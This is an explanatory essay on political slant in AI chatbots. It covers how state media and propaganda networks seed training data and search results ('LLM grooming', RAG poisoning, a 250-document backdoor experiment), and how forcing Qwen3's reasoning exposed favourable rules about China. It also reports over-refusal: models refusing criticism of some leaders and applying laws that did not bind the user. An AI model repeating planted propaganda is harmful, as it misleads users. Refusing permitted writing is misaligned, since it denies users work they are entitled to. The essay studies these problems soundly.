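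Three Chinese models did worse in English than in Chinese, the opposite of what the other tests found. DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese and one in English, while Qwen 2.5 and Kimi K2.5 each scored one point lower in English. Ko suggests that developers deliberately tuned the models to spread Beijing's position among English speakers. Ten questions are too few to support that conclusion, because even if DeepSeek's whole gap came from four questions that it passed only in Chinese, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight.

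The benchmark also immediately fails any answer containing "One China principle", a term that a good encyclopedia entry on relations between Taiwan and China would have to explain. A model could therefore fail even if it accurately reported both governments' positions. Ko, who represents one side of the dispute, scored the answers himself and used a second reviewer only for ambiguous cases. The benchmark is most useful for spotting party slogans such as "reunification of the motherland", which rarely appear in neutral writing.

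### A rule to stay positive

The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, tried to find out why Qwen3 gives favorable answers about China. When asked about China's international reputation, the model answered that the global community viewed the country "increasingly" positively and listed China's work on renewable energy, development and poverty. Pew Research Center surveys show that opinions of China have recently improved, but they also show that most people surveyed around the world still view it negatively, which the answer left out.

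The China Media Project then used a technique called thought token forcing, in which a tester who controls the software writes the first words of the model's reasoning. Its researchers wrote that the model needed to remember its "fine-tuning knowledge about what to say about China" and started a numbered list. Qwen3 completed the list with instructions to keep the answer positive and constructive, focus on China's achievements, and avoid negative or critical statements. The list stayed the same over several attempts.

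Axios overstated this when it described Qwen3 as laying out its "internal parameters". The forced opening implied that rules existed and prompted the model to name them, so it would probably have produced a list whatever its training. The list may be a plausible invention rather than a copy of anything Alibaba wrote. The comparison with other countries is better evidence. When the researchers replaced China with the United States, Kenya or Belgium, Qwen3's list called for neutral and objective language.

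The same pattern appeared with human rights. For China, the instructions on the list were to emphasise progress and avoid references to Western countries or their standards, while for other countries they were to include both positives and negatives. A forced opening alone doesn't explain this difference. Qwen3 seems to have learned to treat China more favourably, though the test can't show whether it learned this from an explicit instruction, from post-training examples or from its pretraining text.

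### Two tests with "balance" as the goal

In September 2026, the German company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark of 967 hand-picked questions on subjects sensitive in China. Its scoring separated balanced explanations from refusals, evasions and answers that repeated the Communist Party's position. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers 17% to 41% of the time.

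Some of the remaining answers were refusals rather than propaganda. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions. Of the two models from outside China, Mistral Small, from France, gave balanced answers to 92% of the questions and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to 70%. That 22-point gap is not much smaller than the 29-point gap between Claude and the highest-scoring Chinese model, so the scores reflect more than state control.

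In one of Aleph Alpha's examples, the reframing came at the end of the answer, where a reader who skimmed only the opening paragraphs would have missed it. Asked about censorship in the United States, Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly balanced description of the American situation, but ended by defending China's management of the internet as a way to preserve stability and national security.

Aleph Alpha also found the party line in 17% of answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American chipmaker Nvidia. It suspects the training data, because DeepSeek and Qwen models generated about 3,500 of the 9.3 million examples, or 0.04%. Such a small share could matter if it included much of the material on Chinese politics, but the figures alone do not prove that it caused these answers.

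Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies and benefits if customers distrust Chinese models. It has published its method and sample answers, so others can check whether the scoring is fair.

Days after the benchmark came out, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reported research on Qwen. The model did not acknowledge the violent suppression of protests in Hong Kong in 2019, and it had "no memory" of Tiananmen Square. These findings are harder to dismiss as a dispute about balance because they concern whether the model acknowledges events, whatever one thinks of the government's reasons for its actions.

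Such results carry some weight because Qwen is widely used. Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) counts more than 460 Qwen models and over 300,000 derivatives. Downloads overstate the number of users, because one company may download the same model many times. Many derivatives will also behave differently from the originals, and Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Qwen had a weaker lean.

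### Official terms in routine work

Most people use chatbots for work and everyday tasks, and few ever ask about Xinjiang. Ozerov therefore also gave models tasks that touched on politics only indirectly. Some models inserted official Chinese terms that imply Taiwan is part of China. OpenAI's latest image model did too, so the problem isn't limited to text or to Chinese companies.

Suppose a small business asks a model for a map of its Asian distributors, or a list of countries for the order form on its website. If the result includes "Taiwan, Province of China", the owner may publish it without noticing, because they weren't asking about politics. Customers who see it will assume the company chose the wording.

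Such a term may come from sources other than Beijing's rules for AI. The International Organization for Standardization uses a similar name for Taiwan in its list of country codes, which software developers everywhere copy, and Ko names the standard as one possible cause of the errors he found. A model trained on thousands of address forms could learn the phrase that way. An auditor can try to separate the causes by checking whether the model also produces, without being prompted, phrases that don't appear in address forms, such as "inalienable part of China".

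Captions carry the same risk. An image model used to label an archive could file a photograph of tanks in Beijing under military parades. The mistake might remain after the model is no longer used, since later users would search by the label.

Models can also refuse political writing tasks. WCBI's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026), based on Associated Press reporting, describes a study in which Claude would make a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to make one criticising China's leader, Thailand's king or Saudi Arabia's crown prince. This shows that a model can treat leaders unequally even where no official-values mandate requires it.

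### Who decides what is balanced

Ozerov acknowledges judging praise of the Chinese government from a Western liberal-democratic perspective. A Chinese reader might reasonably object that this treats one political tradition as neutral and judges others against it. For example, China has lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty, and its government says so constantly. A model that mentions this is correct, but it also agrees with an official narrative. Under Ozerov's definition, the answer could count towards a pro-China lean, while Yang and colleagues would exclude it unless the model used the achievement to excuse or hide something else.

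The stricter rule still requires judgment. The three human experts agreed almost perfectly on which answers were refusals, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their score for reframing was only 0.39. Although they had the same instructions and lists of facts, they often disagreed about whether an answer promoted the official account.

Chinese developers have their own benchmarks. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) describes one of them, CMMLU, which draws on real exam questions about subjects from traditional medicine to traffic rules. Testing this knowledge is a sensible way to correct a Western bias in other benchmarks. But CMMLU also has a "security study" section on subjects such as China's military and American strategy, and the article distinguishes cultural knowledge from the political needs of the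 party-state.

A model chosen as a neutral baseline may also be biased. *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs* used a Mistral model as its "unbiased" control. Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, later found that Mistral Medium denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese, but never in French or English.

Comparing a model's answers can avoid some of the dispute over what a fair answer is. If a model criticizes Belgium and flatters China under the same instructions, readers can see the unequal treatment without agreeing on what China deserves. The same is true when a model answers the same question differently in two languages, provided the judge scores both languages equally accurately. Tests can also include controversies from both sides. Lim and Röttger (2026) wrote 36,000 realistic requests for text on 60 political issues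 from the United States and China.

Some facts can be checked without taking a political position, such as whether soldiers killed civilians in Beijing in June 1989. The total is uncertain, but an official report to China's legislature that month acknowledged more than 200 deaths, so a reply that denies any killing is wrong even by the government's own account. The date of a protest, the imprisonment of Liu Xiaobo, the result of a Pew survey and the name of Taiwan's president can also be checked. Whether Taiwan is a country, however, depends partly on what one means by a country. The Chinese government admits that the centres in Xinjiang existed but disputes their purpose.

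An audit that checked only facts such as dates and death tolls would be hard to dismiss as Western bias. But it would miss a reply that gives the correct date and death toll for the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and then credits the army with decades of stability.

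## Slant inherited from state-controlled media

American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not answer to China's internet regulator, yet their models describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The models most likely inherit this slant from their training data, which includes text that governments have shaped by controlling the press. Developers worldwide train on such text and may not know that it slants their models.

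In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) argued that censorship and propaganda make a country's text more uniform, and that this text then influences AI built in democracies, where developers are always looking for more data. They made this argument before anyone had tested it on commercial chatbots. Authoritarian governments can also use text from democracies to build AI for repression.

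### Six studies of one mechanism

Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang, Margaret Roberts and four colleagues tested the idea in six studies, published in *Nature* in May 2026 as *State media control influences large language models*. Five of the studies concern China, where the researchers could trace particular articles to the government. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts, and another 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

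They first searched for this material in CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. A page counted as a match if it shared so many five-word sequences with a state article that a human reader would suspect copying. About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. For pages about football and the weather, it was close to the average.

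Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer that blocked those sites would still collect most of the matching text. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, explains in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that the same phrases pass through newspapers, apps and reposts until they look like part of the ordinary web.

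The researchers also report that matching pages were 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison is a little unfair because it includes copies of state text on any site but excludes copies of Wikipedia text outside Wikipedia. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12, which is still large.

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data secret, so an open corpus cannot show what they used. The second study tested what commercial models had memorised. The researchers chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked whether it produced the rest almost exactly. GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary ones. Models can reproduce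 only a small part of their training text, so even 3% is good evidence that the training data included such material. But a model that can complete a slogan does not necessarily give answers that favour it, and the words may have come from critics who quoted them.

To test whether state text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues trained copies of a version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese text. The copies were trained on scripted articles, on other state-controlled news on similar topics and from similar dates, or on random Chinese web pages. Every copy then received the same English-language post-training and answered political questions in Chinese. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original almost 80% of the time, where 50% would have meant no difference.

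The original Llama 2 called China an autocracy when asked. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, a copy answered that China was a democratic country whose system "fully reflects people's democracy". The copy trained on unscripted state news answered that China was not an autocracy and called its system a hybrid, while the copy trained on random web pages still called it autocratic. The effect also spread to questions in other languages, most strongly Traditional Chinese and Japanese, whose writing systems overlap with Simplified Chinese.

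The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. It probably overstates the effect in commercial training, because the text a model sees last tends to influence it most, and here the state articles came near the end. Random Chinese web pages also made the answers somewhat more favourable, so government scripts do not account for the whole shift.

If commercial models have learned from the same material, their answers should favour the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English. The researchers had translated each pair into a single language so that the assistants couldn't tell which answer came from the Chinese question. The assistants judged that answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions that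 weren't about China, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The larger models showed a bigger gap when an AI model judged the answers. The answer in Chinese was more favourable 88.2% of the time for Claude Opus and 84.0% for GPT-4o, compared with 68.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet and 72.6% for GPT-3.5. Answers about the British and American governments were not consistently more favourable in Chinese, so a more polite style of writing is unlikely to explain the gap. But several models described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, as one might expect if their training data included Chinese coverage of friendly governments.

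Questions written by researchers may not resemble what people ask. The fifth study used 822 questions from logs of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all of which mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and found the same gap. In half of a sample of political requests in Chinese from the logs, users asked ChatGPT to write something for school or work, so slanted wording could easily end up in a student's essay.

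The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Norway. In such a country, one government's media policy can shape most of the material in the language. The researchers put about 134 questions per country to four models, in the national language and in English. The lower a country scored on the press freedom index from Reporters Without Borders, the more the answers in its own language favoured its rulers. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages differed little, or the local-language answers were slightly more critical.

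The pattern held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language and when they used other measures of media freedom. It did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it was not just a result of models being more positive in some languages than in others. It is still a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from Norway in many other ways.

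### What the chain adds

Each of these results has an innocent explanation when taken alone, but an explanation that works for one tends to fail on another. Commercial developers might clean state text out of their corpora, a small model might be unusually easy to sway, and ordinary Chinese speakers might think better of their government than English speakers do. That favorable opinion could produce the gap between Chinese and English, but it would not explain why scripted articles moved Llama 2 further than other state-controlled news about similar events, or why commercial models could finish sentences characteristic of state media.

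The argument is weakest where it extends the Llama 2 result to commercial models, because outsiders cannot train a second GPT-4o without state media and compare the two. The training experiment also tested only the addition of propaganda, not the removal of criticism, which is the other half of media control. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive but argue that state media control best explains all six results. They seem right about the direction of the effect. It is still unknown how much of the slant comes from state text and how much from other differences between languages.

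The mechanism does not depend on propaganda. In a smaller test on national vaccine schedules, the researchers found signs that public health authorities influence models in a similar way. They expect the influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that few other countries use and for which developers have little text.

### Newer models

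Peer review took almost a year and a half, and by then the companies had retired most of the models in the paper, so the researchers repeated the main tests on newer ones. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, their summary for general readers in Good Authority, they report that the findings held and show the same link between press freedom and slant for GPT-5.5.

The *Cross-National Audit* page on the project website covers nine newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. A panel of six AI judges from several companies scored the answers of seven models, which reduces the risk that one judge's slant decides the result. A single judge scored the other two, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3.

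Unlike the original, the new audit excludes any question that a model refused in either language. This makes little difference for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5% of the questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so its score reflects only the questions it answered in both languages. Since the questions concerned the leaders and institutions of other countries, the refusals also suggest that its caution extends well beyond Chinese politics.

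### The same question in two scripts

Chinese and English differ in grammar and vocabulary, and a translated question may not mean quite the same thing. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, avoided this problem by asking the same questions in Simplified characters, which are used in mainland China, and in Traditional characters. The two versions contain the same words in the same order, but computers store many of the characters under different codes, so a model can tell the versions apart.

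The researchers asked seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta to "tell me about" 582 keywords censored in China, 500 political prisoners and 65 other sensitive subjects. They put each request to each model ten times, and did the same with 491 random nonpolitical nouns as a control. In one pair of answers that differed sharply, ChatGPT wrote in Simplified characters about Uyghur farming, music and festivals, ending with "some tense relations" between Uyghurs and Han people. In Traditional characters, it described surveillance, camps and genocide.

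The overall results are less clear than that example. Ahmed and colleagues used four measures: refusals, how opinionated the answers were, which adjectives the models associated with each subject, and a classifier called CensorshipDetector. They trained the classifier to distinguish Baidu's censored online encyclopedia from Chinese Wikipedia, and it sorted news articles into censored and uncensored sources with 91% accuracy. When the questions were in Chinese, every model differed between scripts on at least one measure, but only GPT-4o differed on all four.

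Some of those differences are poor evidence of censorship. The researchers counted any gap in refusals, whichever script had more, and most models refused more often in Traditional characters, the opposite of what one would expect. The classifier labelled many of the Claude models' Traditional answers as censored and almost none of their Simplified ones. For Llama 3.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each measure that showed a difference on sensitive subjects also showed one for the random nouns. The evidence of censorship in GPT-4o is much stronger, because its answers about random nouns did not differ significantly on three of the four measures.

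The study supports the claim that the script of a prompt can change a model's answer, but gives weaker support to the claim that all seven models have inherited censorship. For example, a Chinese dissident who has moved to Canada and writes to ChatGPT in Simplified characters may receive an account closer to the one available in China.

### Can a state seed the web on purpose?

China's government wrote its newspaper scripts for Chinese readers. In Good Authority, the researchers say they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models, though they expect it to happen. Authoritarian governments are well placed to try because state media articles are usually free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for access or sue to stop AI companies from using their work without payment.

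Russia may already be publishing propaganda for chatbots to absorb. The Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, and named the tactic "LLM grooming". In the best-known test, by NewsGuard, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

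Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objecting that NewsGuard had not published all its questions, had chosen obscure ones, and had mixed answers that repeated a claim with answers that identified it as disinformation. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 21, or 5%, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8%, cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used the link to support a falsehood.

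Chatbots cited Pravda sites almost only when asked about obscure details. Asking whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine never produced a Pravda link, but a question about whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia could, because hardly anyone except pro-Kremlin sites had written about it. Alyukov and colleagues call such a topic a data void. They argue that a chatbot searching the web on such a topic has to use whatever it finds, so these citations reflect a lack of journalism rather than a successful plot.

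The researchers also found that citing Pravda and supporting false claims did not always go together. Gemini never cited the network, yet it gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links, but most of its answers rejected the false claims. But the sample was small and entirely in English, and the researchers did not test whether Gemini had learned the falsehoods in training or made them up.

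The two explanations overlap, because a propagandist who fills a topic with little other coverage has still influenced the model's answer. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a deliberate campaign would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda copies everything. But copying everything takes little effort and covers the obscure topics too.

Later tests that targeted such gaps produced much worse results. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. The questions were chosen because mainstream coverage was missing, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary conversations.

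The think tank Demos studied how chatbots answer questions about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outlet under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), about one in six of 3,000 answers supported the outlet's claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% rebutted them. Demos also warned of what it calls "RAG poisoning", in which propagandists place false stories on respectable-looking sites so that a chatbot's search treats them as reliable. Blocking known propaganda sites would not stop this. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) examined 2,183 search results in nine languages and found that a blocklist missed most of the pages supporting Russian propaganda, because many were on mainstream sites.

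The language of a question may affect an AI assistant's choice of sources more than any propaganda campaign does. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The rate did not rise as the vote approached, as it might have if someone had been flooding the web to sway the result. The researchers attribute the citations mainly to the way the assistants find sources. The assistants did not necessarily endorse the sources they cited, but they were much more likely to direct Latvia's Russian-speaking voters to such sources than other voters.

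### From search results into the weights

All of those tests involved web search, where a company can remove a bad source overnight. Text is harder to remove once a model has been trained on it. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found that Common Crawl held 37 pages from Pravda's English site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab expects these pages to skew future models. They may do so on subjects that few other sites cover, but they are a tiny share of the crawl, which contains about 2 billion pages in a single month. By comparison, the Chinese state's wording appeared on 3.1 million pages of CulturaX, even though the state is not known to have tried to reach AI models.

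Nobody has yet shown that the Pravda pages changed a model's weights. DFRLab tested a large Llama model for memorised text, but its training data ended in December 2023, before most of the pages existed. The model did reproduce, almost word for word, a 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times.

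DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of the nearly 10,000 pages that Common Crawl had saved from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign. Meta may have filtered them out. Common Crawl saved only empty pages from websites in Glassbridge, a network that spreads Chinese state media under other names, because those sites load their text with a script that Common Crawl's software does not run. It did save the text of a press release for a Chinese state television documentary, because the release appeared on ordinary pages.

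DFRLab also cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models with up to 13 billion parameters. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is much simpler than changing how they describe a war. The risk of deliberate seeding through training is therefore plausible but unproven, unlike the risk of seeding through search, which has been demonstrated on neglected topics.

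Developers can reduce both risks if they look for them. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose makers removed Russian state propaganda, including the Pravda sites, from its training data. They knew of no one who had done this for an earlier model, which suggests that many models inherit slant partly because their developers never check for it.

### Telling inherited slant from tuning

When a Chinese chatbot's website deletes an answer that the model has already written, as Ablove and colleagues observed, the cause is an installed filter, not the training text. When the only evidence is an answer favourable to the government, it is harder to tell whether the slant came from the training text or from deliberate control.

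Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek's R1 gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o on 99% of their questions, in both Chinese and English. Because GPT-4o has its own inherited slant in Chinese, such a consistent gap suggests that R1's slant has an additional source. Pan and Xu similarly found that refusals depended more on a model's origin than on the language of the question. However, some of the gap between R1 and GPT-4o could exist because DeepSeek may have trained on more text from mainland China than OpenAI did.

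A model's intended audience is an unreliable guide to its political slant. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested open-weight models adapted for Ukrainian and Russian users. When tested in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least, while the Russian-oriented one rejected it most strongly.

Slant can also arise without either a mandate or propaganda in the training text. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, asked ten models to write criticism of governments. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer countries, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune*. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where those laws do not apply. In nearly all of Gemini 3 Pro's refusals about Thailand and Cambodia, its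 reasoning mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarchy. The model seems to have applied these laws even though they did not bind the user. General training to avoid illegal requests could produce such refusals without any contact from the Thai government.

An outsider often cannot tell from a Chinese model's answers alone whether their slant was inherited or came from tuning, because the filtering that the national standard requires removes the same kind of text that censorship has already made scarce. To distinguish the two, an outsider would need the company's records, or the corpus before and after filtering.

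A model can also inherit a slant that began as compliance with an order. A Chinese company tunes a model to satisfy the regulator, and another developer uses that model's answers as training examples, as Nvidia did for a small share of the Nemotron Cascade 2 data. The second model may then repeat the party line.

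## What censorship and propaganda have done to human audiences

Audits record a model's answers, but not whether users believe them or behave differently afterwards. Political scientists and economists were measuring how people respond to censorship and propaganda long before chatbots existed. Much of their best evidence comes from studies of deleted posts, blocked websites and state television in China. Whether a result carries over to an assistant that answers one person in private depends on why people responded as they did.

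### What the censors delete

The posts a government deletes show what it fears. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts collected posts from 1,382 Chinese social media sites in the first half of 2011, before censors could delete them, and then checked repeatedly to see which posts had disappeared. Censors removed about 13% on average.

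The researchers tested two explanations of censorship against 87 sudden bursts of posting. Under the "state critique" theory, censors remove posts that criticize the government. Under the "collective action potential" theory, they remove posts about any event that might bring people together outside the government's control, whatever the posts say about it. When a burst concerned a protest or a similar event, the share of posts deleted was on average 27 percentage points higher than at quieter times on the same topic. The share did not rise during bursts about government policies and other news.

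Whether a post criticised the state made little difference to whether censors deleted it. In three cases with collective action potential, they deleted about 80% of posts, whether the posts attacked the state or supported it. For three policy topics, including the one-child policy, they deleted about 10% of both kinds. They removed a post that condemned a bomber in Fuzhou and defended the government's record on housing demolition, but left up one that mentioned Tiananmen and accused the Communist Party of breaking its promise of democracy. They also censored a false rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation, because it had started a rush to buy salt.

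The 2011 data could not include posts that websites automatically held back before anyone could see them. So King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, ran an experiment in which they opened accounts on 100 sites and randomly assigned 1,200 posts they had written about current events to those accounts. Writing about an event with collective action potential raised the chance of censorship by 20 to 40 percentage points, while supporting or opposing the government had almost no effect. Two thirds of the sites held some posts for automatic review, but their keyword filters were so crude that, if anything, they caught slightly more posts in favour of the government than against it.

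Other researchers think the theory goes too far. The finding that censors target posts about protest has held up better than the finding that they tolerate criticism. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, pointed out that many posts in the 2013 analysis coincided with campaigns in which the state had asked the public to criticise its proposals. Tolerance of those posts does not show that the state tolerates criticism in general. According to *Dilemma of Criticism*, attacks on party rule itself also make censorship more likely.

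Chinese chatbots refuse to tell users about 1989 even in a private chat, where nobody else can join in. If censors mainly want to stop crowds from forming, such a chat should worry them less than a public post. But the analogy with social media posts is weak here, because a chatbot gives much the same answer to millions of people and the law treats the company as the author. The analogy holds better for the choice of subjects, since the Chinese models in Pan and Xu's audit also refused questions about protests far more readily than questions about policies.

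### What the government posts

*How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) tested most observers' assumption that the people who write the Chinese government's fake posts spend their time arguing with critics. These writers are known as the "50 cent party" after their rumoured fee per post. The paper used two years of leaked emails from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in the southern province of Jiangxi. The emails contained 43,757 posts, nearly all by government employees who sent them in as a record of their work.

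In a random sample of 200, no post argued with a critic or taunted a foreign country. About 80% of all posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. After riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, the office reported creating hundreds of posts on topics such as local economic development and Xi Jinping's "China Dream". The researchers infer that the office was trying to change the subject.

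To test whether the pattern held elsewhere, the researchers identified likely government accounts across China and sent the owners a friendly message asking whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance". Of those who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of known government posters from the leak and 19% of ordinary users.

The national estimate of 448 million posts a year is much rougher. It extrapolates from Zhanggong to Jiangxi province and then to all of China, using two different counts of Jiangxi's internet users. Applying Zhanggong's rate of 0.531 posts per internet user directly to China's 618 million users would give about 328 million. Either number describes a huge effort, but King and colleagues say they cannot measure how far the posts distracted anyone.

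Distraction suits a feed that people scroll through without looking for anything specific. It would mostly fail with an assistant, because someone who has asked a direct question is likely to notice a change of subject. Governments' reluctance to argue may carry over, though. A government that prefers not to draw attention to a grievance would rather have an assistant leave it out than rebut it.

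### Censorship that people could avoid but don't

Few people bother to get around the Great Firewall. In 2014, about 160,000 people a day posted on Twitter from mainland China, where the site was blocked, according to a rough estimate by Roberts and a co-author. That was 0.026% of the mainland's internet users. In Hong Kong, where Twitter wasn't blocked, the share was 1.7%, about 65 times as high. Some of the gap must reflect the popularity of Chinese alternatives such as Weibo, but the block works partly because those alternatives exist. Open Technology Fund, describing Roberts's book on censorship, attributes the effect to impatience, since most people won't spend long looking for one piece of information.

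Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing a free tool for getting past China's internet firewall and followed them for 18 months. Access alone did not lead the students to seek out politically sensitive information. Nearly half never used the tool, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites.

Some of the students also received temporary encouragement, including rewards for answering quizzes about articles in *The New York Times*. They kept reading blocked news after the rewards stopped, so their earlier lack of interest was not permanent. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that newly exposed students were 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 64% more likely to consider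 studying abroad. They also became more pessimistic about China's economy and government.

They told other people little of this. Using a simple model, Chen and Yang calculated that weak demand and limited word of mouth could keep the censorship system stable even if many citizens gained access to an uncensored internet. Yang told the American Economic Association that people who oppose censorship have to think about demand as well as supply: "We need to tell people where to look."

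Students in Beijing are younger and better educated than most people in China, and more able to read foreign news, so the general public might show even less interest. The experiment also measured students' beliefs and intentions, and intending to leave the country falls far short of opposing its government.

The result has two opposing implications for chatbots. If hardly anyone asks about banned subjects, tuning an assistant's answers changes little for most users. But an honest assistant could also mention a censored event while helping with a history essay, much as the quizzes led students to news they had not looked for, and tuning prevents that accidental exposure. The analogy is fairly good here because both cases depend on whether people look for information in the first place. It is weaker on effort, since a student with the tool still had to find a foreign site and read it, while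 a chatbot user only has to type a question.

### When a block backfires

On 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram. Millions of people on the mainland had been using it, mostly to share photographs. Roberts and a co-author used location-tagged posts, app rankings and Wikipedia visits to track what these users did next.

After China blocked Instagram, about 53% of the Instagram users in the data kept posting, which now required a virtual private network (VPN). One VPN app, VPN Express, rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth in the Chinese iPhone rankings. A VPN also gave people access to every other blocked site. The number of new Twitter accounts in the mainland sample jumped more than 600% in a day. The new users mainly followed entertainers and athletes, but within a day or so they were mentioning Hong Kong politics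 about as often as established users did. Blocked pages of Chinese Wikipedia drew about 160,000 extra views on the day of the block, and the pages that gained most included those on the 1989 crackdown.

The researchers call this a gateway effect. It differs from the better-known Streisand effect, in which people seek out information because somebody tried to hide it. Instagram lost almost half its mainland users, so the block did not make it more attractive. The users who stayed wanted their photographs back and came across political news by accident. The figures are imperfect because people who tag their location are not typical users, and the Wikipedia counts include readers outside China. But if the protests were the cause, Twitter sign-ups in Hong Kong should have jumped on the day of the block, and they did not.

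A gateway effect requires people to suddenly lose something they use every day and cannot easily replace. A user who came for help with a spreadsheet loses nothing when a chatbot refuses to discuss Tiananmen, so there is no reason to expect a rush to foreign models. The analogy would hold better if a government suddenly blocked a foreign assistant that millions of people relied on. Even then, changing assistants is easier than leaving Instagram, because a user's friends don't have to move too.

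People can also object to censorship itself. In 2016 an early draft of King and colleagues' paper on fabricated posts made international news, and the party-owned *Global Times* replied with an editorial saying that Chinese society generally agreed on the need for "public opinion guidance". Of the comments on the newspaper's own site that expressed a view, 82% supported the practice. On Weibo, which has a broader audience, 63% of such posts were critical and 30% supportive. Neither group is a representative sample of the population, but the Weibo posts suggest that many people dislike the practice when reminded of it.

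Governments can weaken that reaction by censoring more widely. Zirui Yang argues in *Censoring the Small Stuff* that when the Chinese authorities also remove material with no political importance, people come to see censorship as normal and object to it less. An assistant is well suited to this strategy because users can mistake its political refusals for ordinary safety refusals. The analogy seems close, although Yang did not study reactions to chatbots.

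### Propaganda as a show of strength

State propaganda is often stiff and boastful, but according to the signalling account, it can deter opposition without convincing anyone. A government that can fill every newspaper and classroom with slogans people find ridiculous shows how powerful it is, and people who recognise that power are less likely to challenge it.

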